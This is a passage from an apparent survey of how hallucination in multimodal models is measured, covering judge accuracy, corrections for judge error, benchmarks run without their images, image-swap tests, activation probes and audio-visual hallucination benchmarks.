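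*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by making the model cite its evidence. For each statement about something observable, the model must cite a type of input and a time range, such as the audio from 0:42 to 0:46. The checker sets aside sentences that only draw conclusions and splits the rest into claims. It then tests whether the cited segments together support each claim and whether every segment contributes to that support. The second test penalises a model for citing segments it doesn't need.

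Models can answer correctly and still cite badly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 86% of Video-MMMU questions correctly, but its citations scored only 24.8 out of 100 when people checked them, a rough estimate based on ten questions. Automatic checking was moderately reliable. The best judge, also Gemini 3 Pro, separated observable sentences from reasoning with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds) of 84.2%. Its F1 for deciding whether citations supported a claim was 73.1%.

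Citations make the check practical, but when a cited segment does not support a claim, another part of the recording may still support it. The score therefore measures whether the model pointed to its evidence, which is stricter than requiring it to be faithful to the recording. The check also leaves out conclusions, so a model can describe every clip correctly, draw the wrong conclusion, and keep its citation score.

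### How accurate are the checkers?

Cheng and colleagues compared the judge for FACTS Multimodal with human raters. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for answers that should pass and answers that should fail, was 72.3% for coverage of the essential facts and 78.2% for the absence of contradictions. The judge correctly classified 82.3% of the answers without contradictions and 78.3% of those with them. When it flagged a contradiction, the human raters agreed only 63% of the time.

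That judge has a rubric of written facts to compare with the answer. *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, CVPR 2026) also gives its checkers text. For its VisionHall dataset, twelve models wrote 6,854 descriptions of 4,759 images, and 211 annotators marked the wrong words. The errors fall into six types, most commonly wrong objects (42%) and wrong attributes such as colour (31%). A checker gets the image, the description and a detailed caption written by a person, and has to mark the wrong words and name the type of error.

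GPT-4o had an F1 of 29.4% on this task. Without the image it still had 27.0%, so nearly all of its success came from comparing two texts, the description and the human caption. In ordinary use there is no human caption to compare against. ZINA, which uses one trained model to find suspect words and another to review them, reached 45.2%. Wada and colleagues note that it often misses errors because the reviewing model is too cautious. On an older dataset, where the task is only to decide whether each segment of text contains a hallucination, ZINA was right 88% of the time, so finding the exact words appears to be much harder than detecting that a segment contains an error.

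For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) collected about 104,000 sentences that multimodal models wrote about images. People labelled each one correct, incorrect or "unknown", the last for things that nobody could judge, such as a smell or an object too small to make out. The benchmark leaves out the unknown sentences, so it doesn't test whether a checker can recognise claims that the image leaves open. Each checker sees the image and one sentence, with no reference text, and gives the sentence a score from 0 to 100. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 50% for guessing.

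Gemini 3 Pro had the best average, 79.8%, followed by GPT-5 with 77.9%. Errors about number and about which way something faces were the hardest to catch. Stronger models make fewer but subtler errors. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.4% on captions by the older model CogVLM but 54.2% on its own, hardly better than guessing. The best score by any other checker on Gemini 3's captions was 62.2%, so bias towards its own writing can't fully explain the low score.

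A comparison of two checkers of similar ability isolates the favouritism better.

| Model that wrote the captions | GPT-4o as checker | Gemini 2.0 Flash as checker |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 72.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2 | 72.8% | 74.9% |
| CogVLM | 69.7% | 70.4% |
| Llama 4 | 63.9% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.9% | 55.9% |

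The checkers are within about two points of each other on the first five rows. But GPT-4o is seven points behind on captions by GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is three points behind on captions by Gemini 3 Pro, so each is worse at finding the errors of models from its own developer.

Saito and colleagues found a possible reason why checkers overlook invented details. They paired captions with random images and measured the probability that the language part of Llama 4 assigned to each sentence. Incorrect sentences got higher probabilities than correct ones, meaning they were more typical as text, so a checker that relies on what usually appears in such scenes will tend to accept them. Averaging the scores of two different checkers usually helped, but it raised the result on Gemini 3's captions only to 57.9%.

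*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of these tests. In it, checkers must mark the wrong words in long captions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote captions averaging about 200 words for 1,000 images, divided equally among screenshots, nature photographs, charts, film frames and posters. Annotators corrected the captions, and the words they changed became the answer key. Qwen3.5-397B had the highest token-level F1, at 0.13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.07. Errors about spatial relations were the most common and among the hardest to find. Misread text was easier to find, and Gemini 3 Pro found 40% of the wrong words of that type.

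Checking is hard partly because the errors are rare. The captions contain about 1,700 of them in some 200,000 words, so a checker that wrongly flags even 2% of the correct words produces far more false alarms than hits. Wang and colleagues also had a model insert errors into the corrected captions, and these were much easier to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 rose from 0.12 on the real errors to 0.66 on the inserted ones. The ranking of the checkers stayed similar, so artificial errors can help researchers choose between checkers, but not estimate how many real errors a checker will find.

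### What a claim-by-claim check leaves out

This kind of check examines only the claims in the answer, so, like CHAIR, it doesn't penalise omissions. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes Gamut, a benchmark from the company Meta that addresses this by starting from what a complete answer should include. Gamut has 1,813 questions about images, most of them taken with smart glasses. In one example, the image shows a plate of jollof rice, and the model has to say what the dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it.

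Each question has about 15 yes-or-no checks, sorted by importance. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each one, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of checks with each verdict, the score for one level of importance is

*s* = (*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) ÷ (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

Suppose there are ten checks. An answer that meets five and misses five scores 50%. An answer that meets seven and contradicts three scores (7 − 6)/(7 + 6), or 8%. Counting only the facts covered would favour the second answer, and counting only the share of claims that are correct would give the first 100%.

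Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 58.7%. It missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest, 2.6%, but missed 38.6%. Omissions far outnumbered contradictions for every model, and a test of precision alone would not have counted the omissions.

However, Gamut's score shouldn't be read as a measure of faithfulness. If a question asks for dishes, naming one that isn't on the list does not change the score, so some invented additions are not penalised. Much of the score also reflects general knowledge. Naming the object in the question and removing the image raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 73.7%, so many of its omissions were not failures to recognise what was in the picture.

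### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can estimate the score that an error-free judge would have given. Let *θ* be the true share of contradiction-free answers. The judge's sensitivity is the share of those answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of the other answers that it fails. The share it passes in total is then

observed rate = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*)

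and solving for *θ* gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to models used as judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the formula as the classic way to estimate prevalence from imperfect measurements.

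The FACTS judge has a sensitivity of 0.823 and a specificity of 0.783. GPT-5.1's published no-contradiction rate is 65.0%, so its estimated true rate is (0.650 + 0.783 − 1) ÷ (0.823 + 0.783 − 1) = 0.433 ÷ 0.606, or about 71%. Of 1,000 answers, 715 would be free of contradictions. The judge would pass 588 of these and wrongly pass 62 of the other 285, for a total of 650, which matches the published 65.0%.

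The same calculation for other models gives these results.

| Model | Published no-contradiction rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.0% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 61% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.1% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 32.0% | 17% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 22.0% | 0.5% |

The order stays the same, but the gaps grow by about two-thirds. The last row implies that nearly every answer from Grok 4 Fast contradicts something, which is hard to believe. More likely, the judge catches over 78.3% of the contradictions in that model's answers, perhaps because they are easier to spot.

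The coverage scores raise a similar problem. In the validation data, the judge passes only 64.2% of the answers that human raters consider sufficient, so even a perfect model should score about 64%. But Gemini 3 Pro's published coverage is 68.4%, which the formula converts to an impossible 109%. Either the judge treats Gemini's answers differently from those in the validation sample, or the two sets of figures aren't comparable for some other reason. For example, Cheng and colleagues had people check for contradictions sentence by sentence, but do not state whether the resulting error rates count sentences or whole answers. The table's corrected rates are therefore best read as an illustration of how much judge error can matter.

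The correction assumes that the judge errs equally often on every model's answers. HalDec-Bench gives good reason to doubt this, because checkers miss more of the subtle errors that strong models make. If the judge caught only 60% of the contradictions in GPT-5.1's answers, the published score of 65.0% would imply a true rate of 59% rather than 71%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured such differences on written exam questions using the denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler also shows that using one set of error rates for two models can reverse their order even though the result still looks precise.

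Gamut's scores show a smaller difference of this kind with images. Chen and colleagues scored all 14 models with three judges and concluded that no judge favours its own answers. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, agreed closely. But the third, Qwen3-VL 235B, scored every model higher than Gemini did, and the differences were largest for Qwen3-VL 235B itself (11.0 points) and the smaller Qwen3-VL 8B (9.3 points). It scored the four Llama models between 3.8 and 4.5 points higher than Gemini did.

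Researchers can avoid the assumption by having people label a sample of answers from each model, then estimating the judge's error rates separately for each one. This takes more labeling than a single validation sample, and it has to be repeated for new models because their errors may be harder for the same judge to detect.

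## Does a correct answer show that the model used the image?

A correct answer can come from the image, from the wording of the question, or from luck. Checking the answer's claims against the image can't distinguish these, because a lucky guess can match the image just as well as a careful reading. To find out whether the image affected the answer, researchers have to change or remove the image and see whether the answer changes.

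### Descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without sending any. Their benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as brain scans, handwriting, birds and circuit diagrams. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and the model isn't told that the X-ray is missing. A judge model, GPT-5, counts a response as a mirage if it neither points out the missing image nor expresses uncertainty.

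The frontier models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident answers of this kind over 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a complete report of a normal chest X-ray. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on a brain scan and gave a Texas licence plate number as "BYR 3342". When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 identified it as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as heart muscle. A common instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones, so later releases may not have solved the problem.

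Asadi and colleagues call this the mirage effect. It fits the definition of hallucination used here, since no input supports the description, but they treat it separately because the model invents the input itself and then reasons consistently from it.

The exact rate depends on the set-up. The models noticed the missing image more often in their public chat interfaces than through their APIs, although adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed most of that advantage. The judge may also be too strict. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared two automatic judges of mirages with human labels, and both overestimated the rate.

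In medicine, the invented images tend to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of image, including electrocardiograms and photographs of moles, 200 times each without supplying any image. "Normal" was among the most frequent results, but diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. They falsely told the model that an attachment was included, which makes the test harder, but software often adds such a line automatically. If an upload fails, the model could give an urgent diagnosis without having received an image.

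### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then ran ordinary benchmarks without their images. They define

mirage score = accuracy without the images ÷ accuracy with the images × 100%

and computed it for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) on three general and three medical benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

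These percentages include lucky guesses. The questions taken from VQA-RAD, a set about radiology images, all have yes-or-no answers. A model that is right 70% of the time with the images and guesses at random without them gets a mirage score of 71%, even if the questions contain no clues to the answers. Subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies first gives a fairer score. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and 43.9% without, for a mirage score of 67%. Subtracting the guessing rate of 20 points from each accuracy lowers the score to 52%, which is still high for a test of vision.

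Part of the remaining accuracy may come from test questions that the models saw in training, since naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. Asadi and colleagues also suspect that models use patterns in the questions that people don't notice. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, its accuracy fell in 23 subject categories, rose in five and stayed the same in two. They suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the text when told that there is no image, but picks up extra cues when it assumes there is one. That explanation is speculative, since they tested one model and didn't examine its internal workings. But benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in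 order to find questions that don't require the image, and this result suggests that they miss some.

ReXVQA is a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the questions with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison was uneven, because neither the radiologists nor the frontier models had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. But a model that can't take images should not be able to win at all, so a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

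### Filtering the questions

B-Clean is their method for repairing an existing benchmark. The tester runs every candidate model without images and discards every question that any of them gets right. An optional step, which they skipped, trains a text-only model and discards the questions it can answer. The tester then runs the models on the remaining questions with the images. Here are the results for three models, with the accuracy without images calculated from the published counts.

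| Benchmark (questions kept) | Model | With images | Without images | With images, filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (240 of 1,042) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (514 of 2,000) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
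| MMMU-Pro (428 of 1,730) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

Asadi and colleagues' main claim is that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy that the images added. But in the table, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images on MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, and gained 36.7 points with them. The figures may come from different runs.

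B-Clean removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, but it would have removed much of that even if the text held no clues to the answers. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, and the filter would remove those. With yes-or-no questions, it would remove 87.5%. The share removed is therefore a poor measure of how many questions can be answered from the text alone.

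The filter is more useful for comparing models. On MMMU-Pro, filtering erased GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two also changed places on MedXpertQA-MM, but they were nearly level before filtering and only two points apart afterward. Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing the filtered scores with those of models that weren't used in the filtering.

### A leaky question is not an ignored image

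None of these results shows that a model ignores an image when it has one. Suppose a question describes a patient with a fever, a cough and rust-coloured sputum, and asks what the X-ray shows. A doctor would guess pneumonia from the description and often be right, but would still look at the X-ray. Accuracy without the image measures how well someone with the right knowledge can guess the answer from the question alone. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say explicitly that they aren't claiming models never use images.

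The models' scores on the filtered questions are good evidence that they use the images. Every model had answered all of these questions wrong without the image, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on the filtered MMMU-Pro questions, far more than random variation between runs could plausibly produce. On MicroVQA, though, all three models scored close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. They may have stuck to their text-based answers or failed to understand the microscope images, and we can't tell which from the scores.

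### Swapping the image

A more direct test keeps the question the same and changes the image. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), the model InternVL3-38B had to name the structure from which a "large hypodense mass" (a dark area on a CT scan) was growing. It answered "pituitary gland" whether it was given the original image, an unrelated one or a blank one. The question came from a chest dataset, and the pituitary gland is at the base of the brain.

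Zafar, Murali and Vashist, in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this systematically on four sets of medical questions: PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Each question came with its real image, a plain grey one, or an image from another question, which they call "shuffled". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) defines three measures:

- visual reliance score = accuracy with real images − accuracy with shuffled images;
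- blank drop = accuracy with real images − accuracy with blank images;
- image sensitivity = the share of answers that change when the image is shuffled.

Zafar and colleagues used these measures to study reinforcement learning that rewards a model when its final answer matches the answer key. They trained one version on text-only questions and another on questions with images. On PathVQA, the text-trained version had a reliance score of −0.09, meaning it did nine points better with the wrong images than with the right ones. Both versions scored 63% on VQA-RAD, but the text-trained one kept 81% of its performance with blank images, and the image-trained one changed only 29% of its answers when given a different image. Across all four sets, training with images raised accuracy but lowered sensitivity to 39.8%. They conclude that rewarding accuracy alone encourages shortcuts.

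A sensitivity of 29% is less alarming than it looks, because the swapped image often has the same correct answer as the original when the question is yes-or-no. If a share *p* of the correct answers are yes, a model that reads every image perfectly changes its answer on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of these questions, which is at most half. VQA-RAD contains many yes-or-no questions, so even a perfect model would have a sensitivity below 100% on it.

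A follow-up also weakened the evidence against reinforcement learning. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) used 100 questions from each of the same four sets to test Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three models trained from it. In this paper, "shuffled" means that they cut the real image into patches and scrambled them, and "image sensitivity" is the share of answers that stay the *same*. About 40% of the image-trained model's answers changed in both papers, which the earlier one reports as 39.8% and this one as 60.3%.

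| Model | Real image | Blank image | Scrambled image | No image | Same answer when scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% | 51.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on text | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 60.3% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 69.8% |

When the image was removed, accuracy fell 22 points for the original model but only four for the image-trained one. This is weaker evidence than it appears that training made the model less dependent on images, because the original model may sometimes have declined to answer when the image was missing, which the scoring would count as an error. It scored nine points lower with no image than with a blank one. Training that rewards only correct answers discourages declining, so it could shrink that gap without changing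 how the model uses an image it has. With blank images, the original and the two reinforcement-learning models lost nearly the same amount, between 11.5 and 13 points. With 400 questions, neither reinforcement-learning model was significantly better than the original in accuracy or in use of the image. These results don't establish that this training improves accuracy while weakening the use of images, though the claim is plausible.

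CORAL is meant to fix this by adding a reward during training when the model changes its answer after the original image is replaced with a similar-looking one that has a different correct answer. Its accuracy rose by 6.7 points, although the training and test sets overlap. But it kept the same answer for 70% of the scrambled images, more than any other model, so it is hard to conclude that it relies more on the image.

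Replacing each image with its closest look-alike lowered the tested models' accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. Some of that difference must come from the images, because two chest X-rays can look almost identical and still differ in the one detail that matters. A model that misses the detail will give the same answer to both even if it examines them. These small models also had much less accuracy to lose on medical questions.

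In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) took questions that MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, had answered correctly and confidently, and added noise or blur to the image in steps until it was black. The model could choose "I don't know" at every step. When its share of confident correct answers had fallen to what it could get by always choosing the most common answer, MedGemma still committed to an answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage. Hao and Floresca count all of these answers as mirages, including the correct ones, though they acknowledge that the damaged image may still contain useful evidence.

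They had planned to test two other models, but these gave too few confident correct answers to work with. One of them, Ovis, declined nearly every question in two of the three datasets even when the images were clear, so declining to answer doesn't show that a model used the image either.

### Looking inside the model

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for traces of the problem in the activations of open-weight models, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the response without it gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage" if the model without the image said that it couldn't answer. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the activations. To stop the probes from relying on the topic,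 they used pairs of rewordings of the same question about the same image whose responses had received different labels.

On VQA-RAD, a basic probe of the model's activations was right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the responses was right 62% and 59% of the time. The activations therefore seem to contain some information that the wording doesn't. The probes were less accurate on MedXpertQA, at 68% and 57%.

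Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% on VQA-RAD. That figure is probably inflated. The activations came from a pass over the whole conversation, including the model's response, and the label depends largely on whether the responses with and without the image match. A probe can therefore do well by detecting whether they match, without learning anything about how the model uses images.

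The labels have the same weakness as the mirage score. A model can give the same answer with and without the image because the text suggested it and the image confirmed it. Hao and Floresca similarly criticise the definition for not first establishing that the model could answer correctly with the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from the text and disregards the image. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. To see how much the text helps, they compare the probability that the model gives the correct answer *a*\* after the real question *Q* with its probability after an uninformative question *Q*₀ ("What is the answer?"):

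Prior Harnessing Index = log *p*(*a*\* | *Q*) − log *p*(*a*\* | *Q*₀)

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the real question made the correct answer about three times as probable (assuming natural logarithms). On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the question made the correct answer less probable. Mirage-like responses were still common on VQA-RAD, and Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that something other than the text must be producing them. They present the false image as a hypothesis. They probed the model's image encoder and found no sign of mirages there, and they didn't test whether altering activations would change the answers.

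### Does the written reasoning help?

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it used the image. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions models wrote with images and those they wrote without. In *Beyond Accuracy*, 68–74% of responses made claims about what was visible, and by its measure 38–43% were ungrounded, meaning the model described visual evidence for an answer that stayed the same when the image changed.

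A correct answer doesn't guarantee accurate reasoning. In *Beyond Answer Correctness*, Dahiya and Saini examined a model's explanations for its answers to 200 questions about charts. When the answer was correct, 87.1% of the explanations still made at least one claim that the chart didn't support. Further training reduced this to 35.7%.

Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, compared reasoning with perception by asking models to spot the differences between two photographs. They edited natural images by recolouring, moving or removing objects, and people checked the results. The benchmark has 3,000 pairs. Some have a single difference and are sorted into three levels of difficulty, and the rest have two to five differences. The questions are hard to answer from the text alone, because a model can't use general knowledge about kitchens to work out which cup was removed.

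The table gives three of the benchmark's scores for image pairs with several differences: how often the model notices that the images differ, its F1 for naming the kinds of object that changed, and how well its written reasoning matches the actual differences.

| Model | Notices a difference | Names the changed objects | Reasoning matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 92.5% | 69.6% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90.1% | 60.9% | 44.8% |
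| GPT-4o | 82.0% | 55.6% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7% | 62.8% | 40.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 64.5% | 51.4% | 38.2% |

Lv and colleagues compare the first and last columns and conclude that models see the evidence but misreport it. The 34-point gap for GLM-4.5V exaggerates this, since noticing that something has changed is much easier than describing every change. Naming the objects is closer to what the reasoning has to do, and by that comparison reasoning still lags behind perception, by 11 points for GLM-4.5V and 22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

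Lv and colleagues also asked each model whether two images were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o's two answers contradicted each other on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. They attribute the rise to guessing when the model can't see clearly. However, several open-weight models contradicted themselves less often on the hard pairs, with MiniCPM-V 2.6's rate falling from 23.0% to 10.9%. A model that misses the difference can consistently answer that the images are the same, so a low contradiction rate may only mean that the model didn't detect the difference.

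Lv and colleagues mapped how much weight models gave to each part of the image to see where the failures arise. In some failures, the model gave almost no weight to the region that had changed. In others, it gave weight to the right region but still described it wrongly. Qwen2.5-VL also gave the image less weight as its reasoning grew longer. This might help explain why, in *The Mirage of Multimodality* (Ji, Fang and colleagues, 2025), models that reason at length did worse than chat models from the same developers on 5,000 mostly misleading images. That paper uses "mirage" in a different sense, to mean false details that a model invents to support a mistaken line of thought.

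SPD-Faith Bench compares a model's reasoning with the images. It takes an intervention to test whether a model correctly describes what its answer depends on. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, only one of two inputs, such as the plot summary of a film without its poster. Each model had to answer, predict its answer given both inputs, and state whether the evidence it had was sufficient. Javadov and colleagues then supplied both inputs and compared the model's new answer with its prediction.

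The models expected the missing input to matter far less than it did. This was true in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two the answer never changed. The four tasks differed widely:

| Task | Median share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Genres of a film, from its plot and poster | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network, from text and a diagram | 34.4% |
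| Driving questions, from two sets of camera views | 28.7% |
| Whether a function is even or odd, from a formula and a graph | 7.4% |

The median predicted change was never above 9.6%. The film result is partly due to strict scoring, because adding a single genre counts as a different answer. The prompt also included a sentence saying that repeating an answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that sentence for two of the models, the median predicted change on films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, but in most cases the models still underestimated the effect.

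The models' descriptions of their evidence were also inaccurate when they had both inputs. For 48.8% of films, their responses stated that the plot alone would have produced the same genres and the poster alone would not. When Javadov and colleagues ran the models on each input separately, this was true for only 25.5%. When a model with one input produced a warning that its evidence was insufficient, the warning was often correct, but there was no warning in most of the cases where adding the missing input changed the answer. Running a question with and without the scan is a better way to find out whether a model needs it than asking the model.

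## How are models tested that take in video, sound and text at once?

Adding or removing an input can change a model's answer. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a video in which every visible object is silent and the only sound is a siren off screen. Models given clips like this tend to report sounds that would fit the picture. The researchers found that the models had encoded detailed information about the real sound, but that visual information outweighed it in the middle and later layers.

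Researchers call it a cross-modal hallucination when a model attributes content suggested by one input to another. Ordinary videos rarely expose this error because their picture and sound usually match. A barking dog, for example, is usually both visible and audible. A test therefore needs clips in which the picture and sound don't match.

### Sounds inferred from pictures

*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) is the first benchmark for these errors. Of its 2,136 videos, 1,106 are real and 1,030 have sound taken from another video. GPT-4 used each video's existing annotations to list which things are seen and heard, seen but silent, or heard but off screen. People then corrected these lists, which supply the answers for four tasks.

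| Task | Example | When the right answer is no | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors about the picture | Is the dog visible in the video? | The dog can only be heard | 1,136 |
| Errors about the sound | Is the dog making sound in the audio? | The dog is visible but silent | 2,290 |
| Matching | Do the picture and the sound belong together? | The sound comes from another video | 1,876 |
| Captioning | Describe what you see and hear | (free text) | 1,106 |

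The three sets contain 5,302 yes-or-no questions in total, although the paper's introduction gives the total as 5,816. Half of the answers are yes, so guessing scores 50%.

Most of the six models in the main test did no better than that. PandaGPT had the highest scores on the first two tasks, 58.5% and 61.3%. Video-LLaMA answered yes to almost every question. Later models improved unevenly. A version of Gemini Flash scored 83.3% on questions about the picture but only 63.0% on questions about the sound.

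To test whether the video caused those errors about sound, Kim and colleagues repeated the questions without it. The published yes rates and recall are enough to calculate how often each model reported a silent object as making a sound.

| Model | With video and sound | With sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 69% | 64% |
| Video-SALMONN | 47% | 24% |
| Video-LLaMA2 | 38% | 17% |

For Video-LLaMA2 and Video-SALMONN, adding the video roughly doubled the false reports, which is the effect AVHBench was designed to find. Gemini Flash made nearly as many false reports without the video as with it, so most of its errors must have another cause, such as a general tendency to answer yes. To tell whether a low score on this task comes from inferring sounds from pictures, a tester therefore also needs the model's score without the video.

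Kim and colleagues also replaced both the video and the audio with captions written by specialised models. Video-LLaMA's accuracy rose from 50.1% to 67.2% on questions about the picture and from 50.2% to 62.3% on questions about the sound. The researchers suspect that the language model inside such systems has trouble handling several signals together. But the specialised models may also have extracted information from the clips more accurately, and their captions already separated what was seen from what was heard, which is a large part of the task.

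Training on similar questions helped much more. After Kim and colleagues improved the audio connection in Video-LLaMA and fine-tuned the model on 87,624 question pairs from the same pipeline, it scored 83.9% and 77.3%. Some of that gain comes from learning that "no" is often the right answer in this format. Its score for matching, which requires comparing the two inputs, rose only from 50.0% to 55.6%. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) describes a newer training method that targets sounds that models infer from video.

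### Habits from language and training

Invented content can also come from sources other than pictures and sounds. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) includes a video of finger skateboarding, in which somebody wears tiny shoes on their fingers. When asked "Did you see shoes worn on feet?", models answered yes, presumably because shoes are usually worn on feet.

The benchmark has 1,200 clips, with 200 in each of six groups. Three groups test whether a model relies too heavily on one source: the picture (a visible hammer suggests hammering), the sound (thunder suggests visible lightning) or habits of language (the shoes). The other three use things that often appear together in training data, such as birdsong and trees. Each clip comes with one question about something present and one about something absent, for 2,400 questions in total. Leng and colleagues report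 two scores:

perception accuracy = correct "yes" answers ÷ questions whose answer is yes

hallucination resistance = correct "no" answers ÷ questions whose answer is no

A model that always answers yes gets 100% on perception accuracy and 0% on hallucination resistance, so the two scores together show a bias toward yes that F1 can miss on POPE.

Leng and colleagues tested their explanations by damaging one input at a time. As they blurred the video with the hammer, a model became less likely to report hammering. Adding noise to the thunder made it less likely to report lightning. Blurring the finger-skateboarding video made the model more likely to report shoes in their usual place, because it had less evidence to the contrary. These are single examples, but the interventions are more informative than the scores alone, because the six groups describe how the designers chose the questions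 and a model can fail for another reason. For example, it might report lightning because it relies on the sound, or because "thunder" and "lightning" often occur together in text.

### Speech that doesn't match the scene

A bark indicates that a dog is nearby now, but a cook can talk about an ingredient that isn't in the picture or a step that comes ten minutes later. In *SVHalluc*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used cooking videos to build 2,405 video-question pairs around this difference between speech and other sounds. Three tasks concern content: whether the speech describes the scene, whether a particular object is visible, and whether an event is visible when its description combines, for example, an action from the speech with an object from the picture. The other three concern time: whether the described event is happening as the cook speaks, whether it comes before, during or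 after the speech, and what is happening on screen while the cook describes something else.

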